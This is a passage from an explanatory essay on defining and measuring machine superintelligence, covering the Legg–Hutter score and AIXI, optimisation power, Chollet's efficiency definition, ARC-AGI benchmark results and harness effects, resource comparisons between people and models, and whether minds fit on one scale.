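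### A score that covers every environment

Russell's standard applies to one decision problem at a time. Comparing two agents overall requires a set of problems and a way to combine the results. Legg and Hutter proposed an ambitious version of both.

They describe every problem as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In their "Two Coins Game", for example, the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, "one head" is right half the time and the other guesses a quarter of the time, so the agent should always guess one. But if each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, "two heads" is right 64 per cent of the time, and an intelligent agent would notice the pattern and switch.

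An agent's overall score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, described only by what it does after each possible history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is one environment, such as the Two Coins Game, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, limited to those whose total reward never exceeds 1.
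- *V* is the value that the agent achieves in μ, meaning the total reward it can expect to collect there.
- *K*(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

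The weights are a numerical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests already reward this preference. The expected next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

To see how the sum works, suppose environment 1 has a complexity of 3 bits and environment 2 has 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 in environment 1 and 0.2 in environment 2, and agent B scores 0.6 and 1.0.

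| | Environment 1 (weight 0.125) | Environment 2 (weight 0.031) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125 | 0.2 × 1/32 = 0.0063 | 0.119 |
| Agent B | 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.0750 | 1.0 × 1/32 = 0.0313 | 0.106 |

Agent A counts as more intelligent because it does better where the weight is greatest, even though agent B has the higher unweighted average (0.8 against 0.55).

Planning can also increase an agent's reward. In another of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb it for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and receives sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent will climb if it looks two steps ahead, but will stay at the bottom if it considers only its next reward.

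Unlike IQ, the score doesn't depend on how anyone else performs. But nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter also did not know how well a human would do. Because the brain is specialised for the kinds of information that human senses deliver, they thought people might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms. If so, a machine might exceed the human score without being superintelligent in any ordinary sense, because most of its advantage could come from environments nobody cares about.

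### AIXI, the highest possible scorer

Hutter had already described the agent that achieves the formula's maximum score, which he named AIXI. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It works through all the possible futures in each environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm, because a computer can get ever closer to its choices but never finish the calculation.

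AIXI is a theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, place AGI and superintelligence on a scale whose endpoint is the theory built around AIXI.

The limit applies to the weighted total, however, so many agents could beat AIXI in a particular environment. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses the example of a self-driving car. A car controlled by AIXI would be unsafe to ride in, because AIXI starts with no knowledge of roads and would have to learn about crashes from experience. Google's driving software starts with much of this knowledge, so it would be far safer in traffic, though far worse at almost everything else.

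### The objection from arbitrary priors

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A chess environment might take thousands of bits to describe in one language but only a few in a language with the rules of chess built in. Legg and Hutter's formula assumes a particular *reference machine*, an idealised computer with its own programming language, but mathematics does not determine which machine to use.

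If another reference machine swapped the two complexities in the example above, environment 1 would take 5 bits and environment 2 would take 3. The agents would be the same, but A's score would become 0.9/32 + 0.2/8 = 0.053 and B's would become 0.6/32 + 1.0/8 = 0.144, putting B well ahead. A leads only if environment 1 has more than 8/3 times the weight of environment 2, so even a much smaller change, to complexities of 3 and 4 bits, would put B ahead.

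Switching reference machines can greatly change an environment's weight, because the weight depends exponentially on complexity. It is a standard result that the switch changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the string, but a difference of ten bits can multiply an environment's weight by 1,024.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly AIXI can perform with the wrong *prior*, the set of weights an agent starts with before it has any evidence. Their "dogmatic" prior puts heavy weight on a world where any departure from some fixed routine brings zero reward forever. An AIXI agent with this prior follows the routine as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so, and it never discovers its mistake because it never tries anything else. If the routine predicts only one binary digit in three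 correctly, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than guessing at random.

The score can go wrong in the same way. Leike and Hutter describe an environment where one opening action leads to perfect reward for ever and the other leads to none. If a reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first move. They also proved that any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some choice of reference machine. They concluded that the Legg–Hutter score, which Hutter had helped devise, is entirely subjective.

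Legg and Hutter anticipated part of the problem in 2007 and proposed using simple reference machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter call the machines that cause the trouble unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One attempt to define it, as a property of machines that other machines can imitate with short programs, has no mathematical solution. Requiring a short translation to and from some trusted machine leaves the problem of choosing that machine. The requirement also would not exclude all dogmatic machines, because a dogmatic machine for a very simple routine can need only a short translation in either direction.

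The choice of weights cannot be avoided by looking for an agent that does better in *every* environment, and so leads under any weighting, because Leike and Hutter proved that no such agent exists. For any way of behaving, there is a computable environment that rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes the alternative. But nobody cares about most of these environments, and one agent may well beat another on all the problems that people do care about. The objection therefore rules out a single absolute number for intelligence, but it is much weaker against comparisons on an agreed set of problems.

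Dominitz and Manski also object to the weights. They know of no serious reason to think that simpler worlds are more likely to be real than complex ones, and they note that science finds both simplicity and complexity everywhere. The objection is only partly fair, because some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. There are infinitely many computable environments but only finitely many below any given complexity, so any weights that add up to a finite total must eventually become small as complexity increases. This doesn't justify halving the weight with each extra bit, nor does it show that simpler environments should get more weight among those of moderate complexity, where most human problems presumably lie.

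### Optimisation power, in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed judging an agent by how unlikely its results are. *Measuring Optimization Power* starts from two things: a list of the possible outcomes, and the agent's own ranking of them from worst to best. If there are *N* possible outcomes and *n* of them are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, its optimisation power is

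$$\log_2 \frac{N}{n} \text{ bits}$$

A plan as good as the best one in a million is worth about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Suppose a delivery van leaves its depot, visits ten addresses and returns. It can visit them in 3,628,800 different orders. Typically two of these tie for shortest, one route and its reverse, so a planner that finds either scores about 20.8 bits. A planner whose route is barely in the best 1 per cent scores about 6.6 bits.

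Like IQ, this measure is a rank, but it ranks an outcome among possible outcomes rather than a person among people, so it still works when a machine surpasses the best human. However, it doesn't show how much better one outcome is than the next. The shortest route would rank first whether it saved an hour over the second shortest or only a few seconds.

The list of outcomes poses a problem similar to that of the reference machine. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a comparison of several such measures, starts from a default distribution, which describes what would probably happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Finding the shortest route earns more bits if the default is a driver who visits the addresses in random order than if it is a driver who always goes to the nearest remaining address.

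The number of bits also doesn't show how hard the problem was. A laptop can find the van's best route almost instantly by checking every order. Similarly, a perfect game of draughts is an improbable result among all possible games, however little effort a program needs to produce it. *Measuring Optimization Power* also contains the argument that because a program now plays draughts provably perfectly, playing it seems to need no more optimisation power than water needs to run downhill. That confuses the result with the effort, but the argument does show that optimisation power measures achievement, and that judging how clever the achiever is requires knowing something about how it was done.

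### Agents whose errors people can't find

Yudkowsky also has a way to compare machines directly with people that needs no weights. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, the online reference site he helped to found, defines two ways an agent can be "efficient" relative to a person. Its estimates are efficient if the person cannot predict which way they will be wrong. Its strategy is efficient if it always serves the agent's goals at least as well as the best alternative the person can think of.

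The idea resembles that of an efficient market in economics. Share prices are often wrong, but an ordinary investor can't tell in advance whether a given price is too high or too low. Similarly, a superintelligence might not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but a person who felt sure that its estimate would be ten per cent too high would very probably be mistaken, since the machine could have made the same correction. This is already roughly true of chess engines, as even grandmasters usually do worse when they overrule them.

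According to Arbital, an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain is almost surely superintelligent. This test is useful because it specifies what people would lose: the ability to improve, in their own judgment, on the machine's decisions. However, it doesn't require the machine to do better than people, so a machine that always matched the best human plan but never improved on it would pass, though few people would call it superintelligent. The test is also hard for people to apply, because a brilliant plan and a foolish one may look equally strange to someone who understands neither.

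### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into prediction and steering. *Prediction* is guessing what one will observe before observing it, and *steering* is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. A weather forecaster only predicts, while a taxi driver has to predict the traffic and also choose turns that get the passenger to the station.

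Expected utility also combines prediction and steering. The probabilities are predictions, and choosing the action with the highest expected utility is steering. Chen's definition, prediction plus the ability to benefit from it, divides intelligence in much the same way.

Good predictors tend to agree because they are all predicting the same world. But two agents that are equally good at steering toward their goals may end up in completely different places, as when one drives to the station and the other to the beach. Greater intelligence should therefore bring two minds' forecasts closer together, but it gives no reason to expect their goals to converge.

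Yudkowsky and Soares count a machine as superintelligent if it is much better than any human at almost every problem of prediction and steering where human performance can be substantially improved on. The last condition excludes games such as noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly. Like other definitions based on decisions, theirs excludes narrow systems by requiring superiority at "almost every" problem, and psychologists showed decades ago how important that requirement is.

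### Simple formulas against expert judgement

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways to forecast what will happen to a patient, a student or a prisoner. An expert can weigh the evidence in their head, or a clerk can put it into a fixed formula. The formula can be very crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted which Illinois prisoners would succeed on parole by counting how many of 21 favourable factors, such as having no earlier arrest, each man had. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts.

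William Grove and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 2000 with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that covered 136 comparisons of formulas with experts in health and human behaviour. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in only 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two did about equally well. This advantage held for different kinds of judgement and for both experienced and inexperienced judges. A likely reason is that a formula, unlike a tired or distracted expert, gives the same answer to the same evidence every time.

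Making better decisions in a domain is not enough for greater intelligence. Otherwise, Burgess's checklist would be more intelligent than an experienced prison psychiatrist, which is absurd. In the 1950s, a scoring rule on a sheet of paper could sometimes beat doctors at a particular diagnosis. When an AI system does the same, the result may be medically important, but it is weak evidence that the system is more intelligent than a doctor.

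Defenders of the decision view reply that the definition must include breadth. The checklist makes good parole predictions but can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter build breadth into their score by averaging over all environments. On this score, the chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a trivial learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, repeats the best one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. The program can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

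The reply works, but it restarts the argument about weights, because once breadth matters, somebody has to decide how much each domain counts.

Meehl also noticed a weakness in formulas that amounts roughly to a lack of efficiency in Yudkowsky's sense. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer can see that the formula is wrong and in which direction. A method can therefore beat experts on average and still make errors that any of them could correct. It would make human judgement redundant in a domain only if it left people nothing to correct. Experts should still overrule formulas sparingly, because they tend to see exceptions where there are none.

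### Choosing which goals to pursue

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling machines superhuman based on performance alone. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She thinks this use of the word hides the things about being human that people care about.

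Moral intelligence surely includes judging which goals are worth pursuing, and every measure described above leaves that out, so a tobacco company that planned its marketing brilliantly would score well on all of them. The concert organiser wants profit, and the expected-utility formula contains no test of whether she should. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the rewards come from the environment, and Yudkowsky's measure starts from whatever ranking of outcomes the agent already has. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that decision theorists take a person's preferences as given, even when other people would find them senseless or unethical.

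People who define intelligence as the ability to make good decisions usually say that their definitions measure ability rather than wisdom, and that the two are better kept apart. If a definition required good goals, a machine that was extremely effective at pursuing a harmful goal would count as unintelligent, and people would need another word for what made it dangerous. Russell's warning depends on this separation, because he fears a machine that makes excellent decisions in pursuit of an objective its designers specified badly.

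This answers Vallor if she is asking whether such machines could be powerful, but it doesn't answer her complaint about the word "superhuman", which does suggest a being that exceeds people in everything that matters about them. She agrees with Bengio that powerful and unreliable AI systems are dangerous, but argues that people can say so without using the word. A careful author who accepts her point could write "more capable than humans at achieving goals" instead, though that phrase is much clumsier.

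Ability and wisdom are harder to separate in practice, because an assistant that serves people well has to work out what they want, including what they would regret. Those are facts about the world, and predicting them is part of making good decisions. But a machine could predict exactly which goals humanity would endorse after long reflection without valuing those goals itself. The prediction would count fully toward its intelligence even if it pursued something else.

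## Intelligence as efficiency: how much learning, energy and time it takes

The Legg–Hutter score doesn't depend on how an agent learned to make good decisions, so even Ned Block's lookup-table machine can count as intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a rival definition of intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Block's machine would have no intelligence under this definition.

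### Skill and what it took to get it

In simplified form, Chollet's definition is

$$I \approx \operatorname{average}_{T}\left[\frac{S_T \times D_T}{P_T + E_T}\right]$$

where *T* is a task and *S* is the skill the system reaches at it. *D* is the difficulty of generalising, or how far the situations the system must handle differ from those it practised on. *P* is the relevant knowledge it started with, and *E* is the relevant information it picked up while learning.

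Suppose two learners start with 2 units of prior knowledge each and reach a skill of 0.8 at a task of difficulty 0.5. One needs 2 units of experience and scores 0.4/4 = 0.1. The other needs 38 and scores 0.4/40 = 0.01, so it is a tenth as intelligent on this task although it performs equally well. Block's machine scores zero because its table already contains every situation it can handle, which makes *D* zero.

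Chollet's formal definition measures these quantities by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter do, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. It also leaves out computation, energy and time, which he mentioned only as possible additions. This omission matters because a system can make up for having less data by using more computation. AIXI, the theoretical limit of learning from little data, would need infinite computation.

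Chollet argues against judging machines by skill alone, because developers can raise a machine's skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice. OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game against itself. When OpenAI opened it to the public for a few days, it won more than 99 per cent of its games, but a few teams found ways to beat it repeatedly. Chollet took this as a sign of brittleness, which seems harsh given the program's record. But its training supports his main point, since all that practice produced skill at one game and very little else.

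Learning efficiency matters when a task is new and nobody has collected practice data for it, so the case for Chollet's definition depends on how often that happens. Efficiency doesn't always matter to the person who needs the skill. A patient, for example, has no reason to care whether the surgeon learned quickly or slowly.

### Puzzles that developers could practise for

Alongside his definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and the rules rely only on "core knowledge" that people have from early childhood, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry. Chollet meant this restriction to keep prior knowledge roughly equal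 for people and machines.

Scores on the test stayed low for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by searching through huge numbers of small programs, and language models did poorly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 arrived, which reason at length before answering. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Its tasks take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a best competition score of 24 per cent on the harder version, at $0.20 per task. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5 per cent on the first test and 95.8 per cent on the second.

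The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, believes that some of this skill comes from developers training models on similar puzzles, perhaps unintentionally. Its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, a new task is never far from one the model has practised. As evidence, the paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. The test uses these codes for the colours, but the prompt contained neither the codes nor the name of the test.

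This shows that the model had encountered ARC material, which is unsurprising for a test with public practice puzzles, but not how much of its score came from that exposure. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, is a more telling case. It scores 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 per cent on the next test in the series. Its skill at grid puzzles evidently didn't carry over, although the next test also demands a much longer memory.

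### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players know which controls are available but must work out what they do and how to win. The games contain no words or numbers, and nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

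The score depends on how many actions a system needs the first time it plays a game. An action is a move that affects the game. Reasoning between moves isn't counted, however long or expensive it is. The designers chose actions as a single stand-in for data, time, computing and risk, a decision the paper calls "opinionated".

To find out how many actions people need, ARC Prize recruited more than 450 members of the public for 90-minute sessions in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game. It ranks the people who finished each level by number of actions and uses the middle person's count as the baseline, or the third best if four people finish. The first version of the baseline used the second-best player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, since the standard was so strict that one unlucky early choice could put it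 out of reach.

If *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the system takes, its score for a completed level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An unfinished level scores zero. The technical paper prints the formula with the square outside the brackets, which would allow a maximum of 132 per cent, but its text gives the maximum as 115 per cent. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the formula as it appears above.

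Suppose a person needs 40 actions and a system needs 100. The system scores (40/100)² = 0.16, or 16 per cent. Without the square it would score 40 per cent, so squaring penalises trial and error more heavily. A system that also took 40 actions would score 100 per cent, and one that took 37 or fewer would get the maximum score. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, in this case 200. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because finishing a level that slowly would earn at most 4 per cent, but a system that might have recovered also loses its chance at the later levels.

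Those later levels count for more. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* weights each level by its number, so in a game with five levels the first counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15. The game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. If the system in the example needed 100 actions instead of 40 on each of the first four levels and failed the fifth, its score for the game would be

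$$\frac{(1+2+3+4)\times 0.16}{15} \approx 10.7\%$$

The final result is the average over all the games.

An ordinary person would not score 100 per cent. ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people finished each one. People completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or about 42 per cent. The baseline for each level also excludes everyone who failed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in a low estimate, but the completion counts make it plausible.

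### From 0.50 to 99.9 per cent

At the launch, the technology news site The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.25 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The April revision of ARC Prize's paper, which uses the new baseline, lists Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 per cent and Gemini second with 0.40 per cent. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better, with 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7 in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, but scores rose very fast after that.

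| Model | Date (2026) | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back. The two Astra scores differ mainly because of memory. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the record grows too long. OpenAI found in July that similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while cutting its output to a sixth. The official harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move,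 so the model had to work out the game again each time.

The Provider Adapter seems the fairer comparison with people, because a human player remembers the plan from one move to the next. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models with each other, because it treats them all alike. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings create "a potential parity issue", but he accepts them if developers report the settings and the cost. Comparing scores across the two harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the other harness.

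Memory settings also differ from help that people build by hand. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Much of the intelligence behind the first result presumably came from the researchers.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the Provider Adapter, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The model's notes recorded objects, positions and rules in its own compact shorthand, which suggests that it was modelling the games and not just trying moves. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to win, and acknowledges that it was wrong.

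ARC Prize lists similar scores for later models: 97.46 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00 for GPT-6.2 in November. These scores should probably be compared with Astra's 99.9 per cent, not its 62.7, but ARC Prize's list has only one column for the test, so it doesn't confirm this.

The companies may have trained their models for this skill too. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's jump, and The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning (training by reward) plausible causes. The private games differ from the public ones by design, which makes plain memorisation unlikely, but practice on thousands of invented games could still have helped. The test can't rule this out because it counts only the experience a system gains during the game. In Chollet's formula, everything Astra learned beforehand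 that helps with such games also belongs in the denominator. Astra's result is good evidence that a machine can now master an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, but much weaker evidence of how efficiently the machine learned what it already knew. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

### Words, watts and dollars

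People and machines can also be compared on each resource separately. The training figures below are for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, because the companies with the most capable models of 2026 rarely publish their figures. Those models probably used more resources in training.

| What one counts | Person | AI system | Lower use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words met while learning | Up to about 100 million by age 13 | About 12 trillion | Person, by a factor of about 100,000 |
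| Raw data, from sight or text | About 115 terabytes by age 4 | About 60 terabytes | AI system, by a factor of 2 |
| Calendar time to learn | About 20 years | About 11 weeks | AI system, by a factor of 90 |
| Energy to learn | 3,500 kWh | 21.6 million kWh | Person, by a factor of 6,000 |
| Energy to draft a letter | 10 Wh | About 0.24 Wh | AI system, by a factor of 40 |
| Price of a finished ARC-AGI-3 game | About $35 | About $340 | Person, by a factor of 10 |

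The figure of 100 million words comes from the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Meta trained its model on 15.6 trillion *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process, and a token is about three-quarters of an English word. Talkative households may supply several times as many words as quiet ones, but that difference is small compared with a 100,000-fold gap. However, the model also learned more from its text than a 13-year-old learns from conversation, since it can write programs and discuss contract law in several languages.

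Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and by one of his estimates the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second. That adds up to more data than the model's training text. But most of that visual data is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so its volume can't explain why human learning works.

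The energy comparison depends heavily on which uses of energy are counted. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3,500 kWh over 20 years, and including the rest of the body multiplies that by about five. An American's share of all the energy the country uses, including heating, transport and schools, is roughly 80,000 kWh a year. Counting that share instead of the brain alone reduces the machine's disadvantage from 6,000 times to about 13. The machine's figure covers only the rated power of the chips during training and leaves out cooling, failed experiments and the making of the chips.

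For single tasks the result can go either way. Google reported in 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. If that request produces a letter that would take a person half an hour, the machine uses far less energy, at least if the letter needs no correcting. (A brain uses nearly as much energy at rest as when it concentrates, so one could also say that the person's letter costs almost nothing extra.)

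An AI system can use far more energy than a human brain when it reasons at length. A human brain uses about 3.3 watt-hours per game attempted, based on ARC Prize's figures. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. If only 1 per cent of that paid for electricity, at the 20 cents per kWh that ARC Prize assumes, each game took 17 kWh, about 5,000 times what the brain used.

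The human cost depends just as much on what one includes. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. People finished about 42 per cent of their attempts at the public games, so each finished game cost roughly $35. The private games are harder, so those probably cost more. Most of that money paid for people's time, and the median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes. At electricity prices, the energy their brains used would have cost 0.067 cents per attempt.

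### Does evolution count as training?

Comparing word counts may be unfair to machines, because a newborn child doesn't start from nothing. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that much animal behaviour comes from brain wiring shaped by evolution rather than from learning. A language model starts with random numbers, so its training has to supply whatever the child inherited from hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. On this view, the 12 trillion words should be compared with evolution and childhood together.

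The size of the genome limits this argument, because whatever evolution passes on has to fit into it. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, or less than 800 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Llama's 405 billion numbers take up about 810 gigabytes, a thousand times more. Zador himself notes that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to encode rules for growing them. Evolution gave people a very good way of learning things like vocabulary and the rules of algebra, which it can't have supplied directly. This ability to learn is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

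Chollet's formula suggests a reasonable approach, which is to count the relevant knowledge a learner starts with but not the effort that produced it. Anyone who counts that effort for humans has to count it for machines too, because evolved people wrote the training text and designed the model. The argument from evolution is therefore strongest for skills that natural selection had time to shape, such as recognising objects and moving around, and much weaker for programming, which is less than two centuries old.

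Copying complicates the comparison, because once Meta had trained its model, anyone with enough hardware could run another copy, while each new human expert takes another 20 years. If the training energy is divided among about 6,200 copies, each copy's share is no more than one brain uses while growing up. With a million copies, the share falls to about 22 kWh, although each copy still needs electricity to run.

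An employer who wants a million translators should spread the training cost across all the copies. That calculation doesn't show how well the machine learns, though, because copying a skill is different from acquiring it. Printing a million textbooks doesn't make the author a faster learner. Much of the dispute over training costs comes from confusing the cost of supplying a skill with the ability to learn it.

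### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues keep Chollet's emphasis on learning but reject his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as the ability to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills.

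They regard human intelligence as specialised and expect the best machines to be specialised too. With limited energy and computing, a system that spreads its effort over every task should perform worse than one that concentrates on a few. They would therefore prefer separate systems for folding proteins and folding laundry, each of which learned its job quickly. SAI is quite different from the usual idea of superintelligence because a system could qualify by what it is able to learn, before it is good at anything in particular.

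Goldfeder and colleagues give two sound reasons for dropping human baselines. Machines that practise against themselves or in simulations can overtake people without imitating them, and tests built around people tend to contain only tasks that suit people. A measure of adaptation speed could rank two systems on a task that no human can do, where a test like ARC-AGI-3 would have no human baseline.

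The definition still depends on a comparison with humans, because a system has to "exceed humans" to qualify, which requires measuring how well humans do. The clause about useful tasks outside the human range also depends on people. The paper leaves "utility" undefined and mentions economic value and societal agreement as candidates, both of which depend on what people want.

Learning speed also depends on the unit used to measure it. DeepMind's AlphaZero overtook the strongest chess program of its day after about four hours of training in 2017, while a person typically needs about ten years to become a grandmaster. But AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in its nine-hour training run, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime, so it learned much more slowly than a person when measured by games played. The paper refers to learning under "realistic resource constraints" without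 specifying which resources count, so it has the same accounting problem as Chollet's definition.

Human baselines also make raw numbers easier to interpret. Knowing that a system finished a level in 100 actions means little without knowing that people need 40. Goldfeder and colleagues could use another machine as the baseline instead, but this would only rank machines against each other and could not show that any of them was superhuman. They also criticise rival definitions for requiring an ever-growing list of tests, but anyone measuring how fast a system adapts still has to choose which tasks to time.

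## Whether humans and machines can be placed on one scale

The phrase "surpassing human intelligence" suggests that minds can be ranked on a single line, with mice near one end, people further along, and machines moving up from behind. If they could, the choice of test would hardly matter, because a machine that beat people on one fair test would beat them on the others too. This picture combines the claim that there is only one line with a claim about how much of it humans occupy, and the evidence for the two is quite different.

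### The village idiot and Einstein

In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky argued that people picture the scale of intelligence wrongly. They put the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other, because those are the differences they notice in daily life. On a scale that also includes a mouse and a chimpanzee, he thinks the two would be at almost the same point.

His reason is that a complex organ needs many genes that work together. Because sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, such an organ can evolve only if nearly everyone in the species carries those genes. All healthy people have the same brain parts in the same arrangement and differ only in details. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, while the brains of healthy adults seldom differ in volume by more than a factor of two. Einstein's brain weighed about 1,230 grams, slightly less than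 the average man's.

If AI moves along this line at a steady pace, it might take decades to reach the level of the village idiot and then pass Einstein almost at once, giving people little warning.

However, counting neurons doesn't measure intelligence, since an African elephant has about three times as many as a person. The argument shows that human brains are built alike, but not how much their performance differs.

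### Decades from beginner to champion

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, collected historical data on how long machines took to cross the human range in particular domains.

| Domain | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to better than any human | About 40 years |
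| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to top professional | About 21 years |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained person to trained person | More than 3 years |

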